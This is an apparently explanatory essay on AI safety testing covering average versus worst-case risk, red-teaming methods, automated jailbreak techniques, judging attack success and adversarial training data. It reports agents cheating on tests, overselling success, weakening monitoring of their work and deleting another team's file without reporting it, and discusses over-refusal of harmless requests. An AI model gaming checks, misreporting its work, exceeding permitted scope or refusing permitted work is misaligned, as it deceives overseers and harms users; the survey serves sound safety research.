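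No human experts checked o3's scores, and the three invented clients for each theme and level of vulnerability are not a sample of the public. o3 might also give almost any answer a low score after reading a list of the client's misfortunes. But the scores rose when the questions contained more about the client, which suggests that they depended at least partly on the advice.

*Safe for Whom?* is as much a problem for averages as for jailbreak tests, because an average over all users can hide a small group that is doing badly. If $u$ stands for a user's circumstances and $g$ for a group of users, a tester could instead report

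$$R_{\text{group}} = \max_{g}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(x,u) \mid u \in g\,]$$

the average harm in whichever group fares worst. This is a worst-case measure, but the maximum is over groups of people rather than over an attacker's choices. Someone can accept the case for worst-case thinking without supposing that anyone is hostile.

Agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor, also misbehave on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on such tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The margins of error are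 wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

AISI found that every model it tested for cheating cheated. It counted an agent as cheating if the agent broke the rules of a cybersecurity test or went outside the permitted scope, and AISI did not prompt any model to do so. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, with 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that had withstood every attack on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Resistance to jailbreaks evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well when nobody is attacking it.

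However, Gray Swan and AISI designed their scenarios, so their rates don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. One announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting a test it had failed to convert. Agents severely weakened the monitoring or review of their work, without permission, in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. Both collections came from ordinary use, so a developer who used one to estimate the rates in the other could be wrong by a factor of more than ten. The distributional framing is right to focus on how often these harms occur in ordinary use, but that frequency is hard to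 measure.

### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, raise a difficulty that would remain even if nobody could jailbreak a model. A phishing email might tell its recipient about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The email is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Since the same text could be an ordinary work email, a model could avoid ever writing a phishing email only by refusing to write emails.

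They make the same argument about biological weapons, since most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about general biology. The argument also applies to disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media contributed about fifty times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise accurate news stories for someone who then added misleading context.

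Their argument shows that harm isn't really a function of the input alone. If $z$ is the user's purpose, which the model can't observe, then

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\,h(x,z) \mid x\,]$$

If 999 marketers and one fraudster all send the same request, a model that sees only the request has to treat them all alike, so it can't refuse the fraudster without also refusing the marketers. More training won't help, because nothing in the input shows which sender is the fraudster.

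Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim to misuse and allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to refuse all nude images, because that burdens legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would.

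A reply published soon afterwards, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of these points but rejects the blanket conclusion. Some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and developers have to work out which. The phishing email suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument especially well because it looks exactly like an innocent one. A request for complete instructions for a weapon reveals much more. An attacker could break it up into harmless-looking questions, but would then need to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Refusals can therefore still hold back people who lack that knowledge, which improves safety without guaranteeing it.

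Moving the defence outside the model doesn't remove the adversary either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stopping phishing with email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, but attackers try to get past those too. Their argument counts against treating the model as the only thing to defend.

They also ask what an attacker gains from a model compared with existing models, search engines and other tools. In the notation for budgeted risk, an attacker with budget $B$ gains

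$$\Delta(B) = H_{\text{with}}(B) - H_{\text{without}}(B)$$

where each term is the most harm the attacker could expect to do with or without the model. A jailbreak test bears only on the first term. If the same help is a short search away, a perfect jailbreak may add almost nothing.

The difference a model makes is hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor credit OpenAI with comparing its model against the internet in a study of biological threats. But the study covered only the search for information, and someone building a weapon also needs a laboratory, materials and equipment. A framework they helped develop rated the added risk from openly released models as low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent.

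The judgement about software flaws was made in 2024 about the models of that time. It may no longer hold for current systems, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The second term also changes, because each capable open-weight release gives attackers another model they could use instead. This reduces the risk that the next model adds, even if that model is more dangerous in absolute terms.

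### The cost to everyone else

If harm means only forbidden answers, a chatbot that refused every request would have zero worst-case risk and zero average risk. A tester can correct this by counting each wrongful refusal as a small harm. Each such refusal then raises the average risk but leaves the worst-case risk unchanged as long as something worse can happen. A developer who looked only at the worst case could therefore keep adding restrictions without seeing the harm from wrongful refusals.

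Over-refusal is a real fault. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused more than a third of them. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current chatbots refuse harmless questions, but it shows how far refusal training can overshoot. Restrictions on a whole model can hurt users more. The US government's limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also affected people with harmless uses for it.

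Whether a defence is worth its cost depends partly on how common attackers are. Suppose that a defence adds a share $d$ of errors on ordinary inputs and removes a share $s$ under attack. If attackers send a fraction $q$ of the inputs, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

$$q\,s > (1-q)\,d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{d}{d+s}$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind for image classifiers. One defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, which by the formula means it removed about 13 errors under attack for each one it added in ordinary use. A second defence was never the best choice, however common attackers were.

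For a chatbot, 7.1% would be a very high threshold, but the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a successful attack does $L$ times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the condition becomes $q\,s\,L > (1-q)\,d$. When $L$ is 1, a filter that stops half of all attacks and wrongly refuses one harmless request in a thousand is worthwhile only if at least about one request in 500 is an attack. When $L$ is a million, two attacks in a billion requests are enough.

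This is the best answer to the objection, but it doesn't justify strictness everywhere. Heavy restrictions are easy to defend for weapons capable of mass killing and hard to defend for emails. Much of biology falls in between, with many legitimate users and a few potentially catastrophic ones. Whether heavy restrictions are justified there depends on $L$ and $q$, and estimates of both can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

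### Red teaming for show

A company that says it has red-teamed its model may have spent months on the work or an afternoon. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues examined such exercises in industry and the research literature and found little consistency in what testers attacked, who they were, what resources they had or what happened to the results. The purpose was often vague too. They thought that red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre, a visible precaution that reassures people without doing much to protect them.

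Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers have a reason not to search too thoroughly for ways to misuse their models. If red teamers get a model to produce dangerous text, the developer can train it to stop and avoid bad publicity. If they build an effective hacking system around the model, there may be no fix, and the developer would have to admit to releasing something it knew attackers could use. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose that outsiders do this work, and that it be used to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think the answer to whether people can misuse a model is "always yes". They also say that outside testers have interests of their own, and that much of the early evidence on biological risks came from groups with a few closely connected funders.

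The sycophancy episode shows another way testing can become a formality. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something wrong, but the company went ahead with the release despite their doubts. It has since promised to let such judgements block a launch even when the numbers look good.

Outside testing, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, has become much more substantial since 2024. Gray Swan publishes results for each model and has run 19 public red-teaming competitions since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. Findings can also lead to restrictions on a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. These developments address much of the complaint about vague aims and unreported results.

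It is still unclear whether outsiders can check the testers. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents the public from inspecting them. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### The framing and its practice

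Unrealistic attackers and red teaming for show are faults in how testing is done. A tester can say who the attacker is, consider what else that attacker might do, report how much effort the test involved and name the people who will act on the result. The adversarial framing allows all of this, and some testers were doing most of it by 2026.

Harm in ordinary use and the burden on legitimate users are objections to the adversarial framing itself, at least when someone presents it as a complete account of safety. Worst-case risk doesn't measure how many people get bad advice or how many harmless requests a model refuses, no matter how realistic the attacker is. Developers have to measure those separately and then decide how much of one kind of harm to accept to reduce another.

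Testers can answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument by attacking the whole system, including account monitoring and email filters, instead of the model alone. But no amount of attacking the system can show what an attacker could have done without it. That requires comparing what attackers can do with and without the system.

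## How does red teaming find failures?

Attacking a whole system takes more planning than typing hostile questions into a chatbot. The US military developed red teaming in the 1960s to simulate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Computer-security teams later used it to look for ways into networks. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's exercises with outside experts in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*.

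### Planning the attack

The team begins by choosing a threat model. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the damage someone could suffer and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. A team that starts from a favourite technique is more likely to find failures that don't matter to anyone.

One example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The damage is that the user clicks on a link that installs malware. The attacker is a scammer who can email the user but has no access to the assistant. Language models often confuse the text they are summarising with instructions, and this weakness lets the scammer hide a prompt injection in the email. Once these are specified, the testers know what to try, what would count as success and what to skip. For instance, if a small model can't read a certain encoding, they needn't try attacks that use it.

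A red team's threat model can include users who mean no harm. Microsoft's testers have played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds. They also asked an image generator for office scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's sex, then made 50 images per request and counted the men and women by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user gets it than when someone has worked to extract it. Such tests partly answer the complaint that adversarial testing ignores ordinary harm. They are still adversarial in the sense used by *STAR* (2024), which distinguishes red teaming from innocent use by the tester's intention to make the model fail.

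The threat model determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Outsiders bring knowledge that a company lacks and have less reason to be lenient with its product. But they may have interests of their own, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access to a model can give a tester an unfair advantage in research or business.

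Testers also need a suitable version of the system. Testing a model without its safeguards gives an early idea of what malicious users could do with it, although the finished version may behave quite differently. Testing the released product covers everything an attacker would face, including monitoring and account bans, but by then the public is already using it.

The rules depend on what the team wants to learn. OpenAI lets testers explore freely when it is looking for unfamiliar risks, and gives them fixed topics and threat models when it is checking known ones. It usually asks them to record the conversation, the type of harm, its severity and how they judged that severity. Both companies recommend mental-health support for testers, who may spend hours reading disturbing material. Newly found jailbreaks also need to be protected from leaks, which would help real attackers.

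Deciding when to stop red teaming is hard. Bullwinkel and colleagues adopt the computer security goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. In principle, a team could stop once the cheapest attack passes that point, but there may be cheaper attacks it hasn't found. In practice, exercises tend to end when the time, money or allotted attempts run out.

### People as attackers

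Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first large experiments with human attackers. In it, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks, each an open-ended conversation in which the worker tried to make a chatbot say harmful things. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. It could be any of three sizes (2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), with one of four safety treatments.

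At each turn the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Because a model's answers vary, this gave the worker two chances to catch a failure. It also produced pairs of answers for training a preference model, a reward model that scored how harmless an answer was. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

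| Treatment | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | One sample conversation showed the model how to act as a chatbot | No easier or harder to attack at larger sizes |
| Prompting | Fourteen sample conversations showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | About as easy to attack as with no treatment |
| Rejection sampling | The model wrote 16 answers and the preference model picked the two least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, but often evasive |
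| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training rewarded answers that the preference model scored highly | Harder to attack at larger sizes |

In Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed set of inputs, prompting made models much less toxic. Surprisingly, it helped very little against people who could choose their own attacks. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed inputs may have been less adversarial.

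The best-known finding, that reinforcement learning made larger models harder to attack, calls for more caution. The trend appeared in the preference model's scores, which the chatbots had been trained to raise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The larger models may have been safer, or they may just have been better at getting high scores from the preference model.

### Programs as attackers

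Paying people to write attacks is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model to write them instead. Their target was a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model classified each answer as offensive or not.

In the simplest version, the attacker only had to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 questions, most of them innocuous, and 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Many of the failures followed common patterns. For example, the chatbot often played along when a question invited it to imagine doing something unethical. Other searches found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the chatbot's training data, and some replies that gave out real telephone numbers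 in the wrong context, including a suicide helpline's.

Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the attacker more effective. If $r$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive, their training in effect maximised

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\,[-\log(1-r)] \;-\; \alpha\,K$$

where $K$ measures how far the attacker's choice of words has drifted from its starting point. A large $\alpha$ keeps the questions varied and natural, while a small one lets the attacker concentrate on whatever works. At $\alpha = 0.3$ more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The attacker had discovered that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well, and it kept asking. At $\alpha = 0.4$ its questions were about as varied, and as likely to succeed, as those written by paid human attackers.

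Researchers have since developed many kinds of automated attack. They differ in how they search and in how much access they need.

| Type of attack | How it searches | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Calculates which changes to a string of characters would make a forbidden answer more likely, makes one and repeats | The model's internals, or those of a similar model if the attack carries over |
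| Refinement by an attacker model | A second model reads each refusal and rewrites the request | Sending messages and reading replies |
| Reusable templates | People or programs write a wrapper that fits many requests, then vary it | Sending messages and reading replies |
| Repeated sampling | Sends the same request, or slight variations, until an answer gets through | Many cheap attempts |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacker model on a score for each reply | Very many replies and an automated judge |

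Gradient search has attracted much of the academic attention, but Bullwinkel and colleagues find that simple methods often work just as well. Gradient search takes a lot of computation and requires access to a model's internals, which most commercial systems don't expose. Someone with that access can do more damage with other methods. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared gradient search with a method that disables the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing. On two older Llama models, the second method's success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending on the judge.

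Attackers without such access can develop their attacks on other models. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on six small open models and trained another model to predict how many of the six an attack would defeat. Their attacker repeatedly rewrote low-scoring attempts without querying the larger commercial systems they later tested. Many of the resulting attacks also worked on those systems. A developer monitoring its traffic for suspicious activity would not detect this kind of search while it was under way.

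Automated attackers, like the reward-seeking systems discussed earlier, exploit flaws in whatever scores them. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker asked Llama 2 how to find out whether a cat was a good friend. The model replied that cats aren't sentient and can't be friends with people. The attacker had exposed a failure in the automated judge, which put the probability that this reply was toxic at 99%.

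Programs also tend to repeat themselves, as the questions about invisibility show. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore required their attacker to vary its attacks and cover six categories of failure. Given the same number of queries to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker found 47 failures, human experts found 12, and templates found 18. The exact ratio deserves little weight because Wei and colleagues also built the detector that scored the results, and it was 89% accurate.

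People and programs each find failures that the other misses. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies never appeared in an earlier collection of human attacks. About 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the programs'. A developer who relied on the human collection would have learned less about how the chatbot responded to polite questions.

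### Judging the answers

A red team can't report a success rate until someone defines success. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on an automated judge.

In a test of how much the choice of judge matters, eight automated judges scored the same 1,040 answers, which Llama 2 and Llama 3 had produced under a gradient-search attack. For Llama 3, the share of answers counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. All eight judges counted 10 of the 1,040 answers as successful and 918 as unsuccessful. They split over the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator considered successful.

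The judges could also disagree about which model was safer. One found Llama 2 easier to attack (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), while another found Llama 3 easier (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). The annotator saw little difference. Part of the disagreement was error, because the second judge often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. But the first judge mostly didn't flag fake news and fake reviews, and whether those are failures depends on what is being judged. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding somebody's underwear, which more or less met the request but which nobody would have believed. The story is a failure if the test is whether the model complied, but not if the test is whether the answer could do harm.

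Human judges don't always reliably determine whether an attack succeeded. Wan and colleagues had only one annotator, the first author. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' attacks, agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the five-point ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to at most 0.55. Some answers also need an expert to judge them, since a crowdworker can't easily tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

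Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attacks. Twenty saw red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible inputs for as many different failures as possible. The other two saw it as detecting kinds of bad content defined in advance, such as hate speech or self-contradiction.

Practitioners were also unsure what to count as a failure. An attack might work on one model and not another, or work once and then fail. A model might refuse at first and then give the harmful answer. One practitioner pointed out that fictional instructions for a bomb endanger nobody. Two didn't know whether reproducing the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song violated copyright, and another, working abroad, hesitated over questions about smoking cannabis because the law at home was different. Some relied on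 their own judgement. One removed 100 copyright requests from a widely used test set after disagreeing with its labels, and another treated illegal activities as a more serious harm than fake news about celebrities.

All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about company red teams. They are better evidence about public test sets, which other researchers reuse along with the definitions of harm built into them. None of the interviewees had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. Nineteen tested only single messages, although a model that refuses a request outright may comply if the user builds up to it over a conversation.

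### From a finding to a fix

After a team records a failure, the company has to decide whether the model did anything wrong. At OpenAI, staff check each finding against existing policies, and if none applies, they decide whether to write one.

Some failures can be fixed with ordinary engineering. Microsoft's testers found that an outdated component in a video-processing product could let a doctored video file reach the company's internal resources. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network. Failures in the model itself are harder to repair because nobody can identify a faulty line of code. Testers of OpenAI's first commercial image generators got sexual images past the safeguards by describing things that look like what the filters were meant to block. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release, which made such images harder to obtain but didn't prove that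 no other description would work.

A developer can also retrain the model on the attacks, or turn them into a test to run on every later version. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used testers' requests as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and automatically checked whether the system refused or safely reworded each one. Repeating an automated test like this is much cheaper than repeating the original exercise. But the test doesn't change, so a later model can pass it and still fail against a new kind of attack.

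Fixing one weakness may open another, so Microsoft put its small Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "break-fix cycle". They expect repeated rounds to make attacks harder but don't expect the work ever to be finished.

### Who does the testing

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and noted that developers do much of this work themselves and don't publish all their methods. This is because, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, the results may be offensive or embarrassing, which gives companies a strong incentive to keep them private.

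Outside testers include non-profits such as FAR.AI, companies such as Gray Swan and government bodies such as AISI. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red teaming in 2024. Public contests bring in far more people. One organiser told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a single competition had produced more than 2 million interactions, too many for people to read, so the judging had to be largely automatic.

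In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that no single in-house team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that testing now requires. The company has given money without conditions to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and it is recruiting specialists for its own exercises. Groups at NYU (2026) and the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026) each received $25,000. University researchers also depend on companies for access. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off the practitioner's laboratory because its red-teaming requests broke the terms of use.

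The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the largest models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also assess and mitigate those risks more broadly, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article leaves it to codes of practice and technical standards to specify who should attack the model, how much effort they should make and what result would be good enough.

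### What a red team can't count

In a study by Perez and colleagues, the same chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of one attacker's questions and more than 40% of another's. Each figure depends on the attacker as well as the chatbot, so neither is the chatbot's failure rate in ordinary use.

If a red team draws its inputs from a distribution $Q$, its success rate estimates the average of $h(x)$ over $Q$. To convert this into average risk over ordinary use, $D$, a tester would have to weight each result by how much more or less often the input turns up in ordinary use:

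$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\,h(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\right]$$

Nobody can supply that ratio for an attack that a person improvised. The formula also fails if ordinary users sometimes trigger harm with inputs the red team would never try, because $Q(x)$ is zero for those inputs. Testers can send a successful attack repeatedly to estimate $h(x)$ for that input. This measures how reliably the attack works, but not how many people will send it.

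Perez and colleagues say that if no question draws a harmful reply, this is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question tested. The crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment made almost 39,000 attacks but still left large gaps. About 50 of them made 80% of the attempts, and some, who were paid by the task, repeatedly reused one template for insults. Anthropic's own staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the crowd's data contained no attacks of this type. The models had also been trained on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that asked for a malicious program, so the experiment did not show whether the models would have written one.

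## Does data collected by attacking a model make the next model safer?

Developers often train on what a red team finds, so the training misses whatever the red team missed. If nobody on the team asks for a malicious program, the next model isn't trained to refuse one. In adversarial data collection, people or programs write inputs that a particular model gets wrong, and the developer uses them to train or test a later model. (In classical adversarial training, an algorithm computes such inputs during training.) The usual alternative is to collect examples from people who aren't trying to beat a model. Money spent on one kind can't be spent on the other, so a fair comparison needs similar numbers of both. The most careful comparisons date from 2019 to 2021 and used models far weaker than current chatbots.

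### Build it, break it, fix it

An early comparison concerned filters for offensive messages, which trolls try to get around. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, improved such a filter in a loop:

1. Build: the researchers train a classifier to flag offensive messages, starting with about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. Break: crowdworkers write messages that they consider offensive but that the classifier marks as safe.
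3. Fix: the researchers retrain the classifier with these messages added, then send it back to the crowdworkers.

The researchers ran the loop three times and collected 1,000 messages each time. After the first round, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, crowdworkers wrote another 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. For every offensive message in both collections, the researchers added nine harmless ones from friendly small talk.

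They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged messages that really are offensive) with recall $R$ (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, the results were:

| Test | Original classifier | After training on ordinary messages | After training on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
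| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Each kind of training helped most on its own kind of test. The adversarially trained classifier lost five points on the Wikipedia comments because it flagged more harmless ones. For every 1,000 offensive comments, it caught 861, up from 815, but it also flagged about 346 harmless ones, up from 141. Training on the attacks had made it more likely to flag comments in general, much as refusal training can make a chatbot refuse harmless questions.

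The crowdworkers' scores are better evidence that the loop worked. They could earn up to five points a round, with two tries for each point. The average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. But nobody attacked the classifier trained on ordinary messages, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement required adversarial data.

The protection was also narrow. When crowdworkers attacked the final classifier with replies to a conversation instead of single messages, their average rose again to 2.89. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but cruel as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The three rounds had contained only isolated messages, so the classifier had not been trained to use the context of a reply.

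### Attacking the chatbot itself

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers attack various chatbots instead of a filter. The crowdworkers tried to provoke unsafe replies in 14-turn conversations and labelled each reply. The resulting 5,784 conversations are known as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. The researchers used them, together with older collections, to train a filter that changed the subject whenever it detected something offensive.

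The filter scored an F1 of 80.8 on new attack conversations, while similar filters trained without this data scored about 61. On three older tests its score was at most two points lower. Human judges examined replies in 180 attack conversations and accepted 55% of those from a chatbot with no filter, 87.2% with a filter trained only on the older collections, and 94.4% with the new filter. The relevant improvement here is the last one, which amounts to 13 conversations.

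The new filter also raised fewer false alarms. In ordinary chat, it made the chatbot change the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the filter trained on older data. This result probably differs from Dinan and colleagues' partly because the attack conversations included about 42,000 harmless training messages as well as 27,000 offensive ones, so the filter could learn that a message in a hostile conversation may still be harmless. Better pre-training also helped. A newer model trained on the same data as Dinan and colleagues' final classifier scored 85.0 on the Wikipedia comments, compared with 78.0 for that classifier.

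Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain on attack conversations to the attacks, since a version of the filter given only single messages still scored 78.3. But they had no comparison group of ordinary chatbot conversations, so some of the benefit may have come from training on chatbot conversations, which the older collections lacked.

### Tests made of one model's failures

The original classifier has an F1 score of zero in the table because the test was built only from adversarial messages that had already fooled it. A similar problem affects any test built from one model's mistakes.

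Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and ten of those mistakes are the same. A test made up of only the first model's 50 failures will score the first model at 0% and the second at 80%, although they are equally accurate. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make this objection to adversarially built tests. A model can do well on such a test by making different errors instead of fewer. The test also leaves out whatever the attacked model already does well, so it can't detect whether a later model has lost that ability.

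Bowman and Dahl were responding to a movement that included *Dynabench* (2021), in which people repeatedly wrote new test questions to fool current models. The movement's supporters wanted a moving target because models were reaching the top scores on fixed tests while still making obvious mistakes. Bowman and Dahl agree that the fixed tests were poor, but they would rather make them larger, broader and more accurately labelled. They also see a use for occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find failures in different systems. Contestants attack every system afresh, which avoids the unfairness of reusing one model's mistakes to test others.

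Their argument is about test data, but examples that make a bad test might still make good training data. To find out, researchers need to test models trained on these examples with something other than more attacks.

### Fooling a model by random assignment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran such a test with 741 crowdworkers. The workers read the openings of Wikipedia articles and wrote five questions about each, marking the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to try to fool the model BERT, to try to fool the model ELECTRA, or just to write questions. Everyone got the same base pay, and those attacking a model earned a bonus for each question it answered wrongly. Because assignment was random, differences between the datasets came from the task and not from who had signed up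 for it.

The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group and also tested them on three sets of questions that earlier researchers had collected by attacking models. A third model, RoBERTa, had a rate of exactly correct answers 6 to 9 percentage points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones.

On nine of 12 question sets from other domains, however, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled it. On six, the gap was more than ten points. BERT got 35.1% of biomedical questions exactly right after training on ordinary questions, compared with 23.5% after training on the adversarial ones. It often did better on DROP, a set that needs a lot of arithmetic, after training on the adversarial questions, but DROP's creators had also collected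 it adversarially.

Models trained on a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, including those it answered correctly, usually did better than models trained only on the questions that fooled it. On the biomedical questions, training on the random sample raised BERT's score to 30.3%. A red team that records only its successful attacks may therefore be discarding useful training data.

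In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues reported a more favourable result for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Training on their adversarial data produced the best scores of the time on several ordinary tests. They too kept failed attacks in the training set. Kaushik and colleagues also found smaller losses when they added the adversarial questions to existing ordinary data instead of using them alone.

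The study tested question answering, not safety. Even if learning from trick questions about Wikipedia makes a model worse at biomedical questions, learning to refuse requests for weapons may not have a similar effect on a chatbot. The study does show, however, that doing well against further attacks is weak evidence of doing well elsewhere.

### What happens after many rounds

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of attacks, while Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To keep this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs of text. In each round, three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 statements, some that followed from a paragraph and some that didn't. One group had no model to fool, another attacked a fixed model, and the third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

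Researchers wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements without trying to fool any model. Ordinary data gave the best results on this test for the first four rounds, but its benefit then levelled off while adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, well below the 93.2% that people scored.

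Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged a small number of adversarial examples better value than many ordinary ones. A developer who can afford only a few rounds of collection might reasonably choose ordinary examples.

The study also covered unusually little text, only ten paragraphs. By the end, the researchers had roughly 700 examples for each paragraph, and nobody could attack a general-purpose chatbot that densely on every subject. Repeated attacks made the model better at inference on those paragraphs but not in general. On two outside tests, the models did about equally well whichever data they were trained on.

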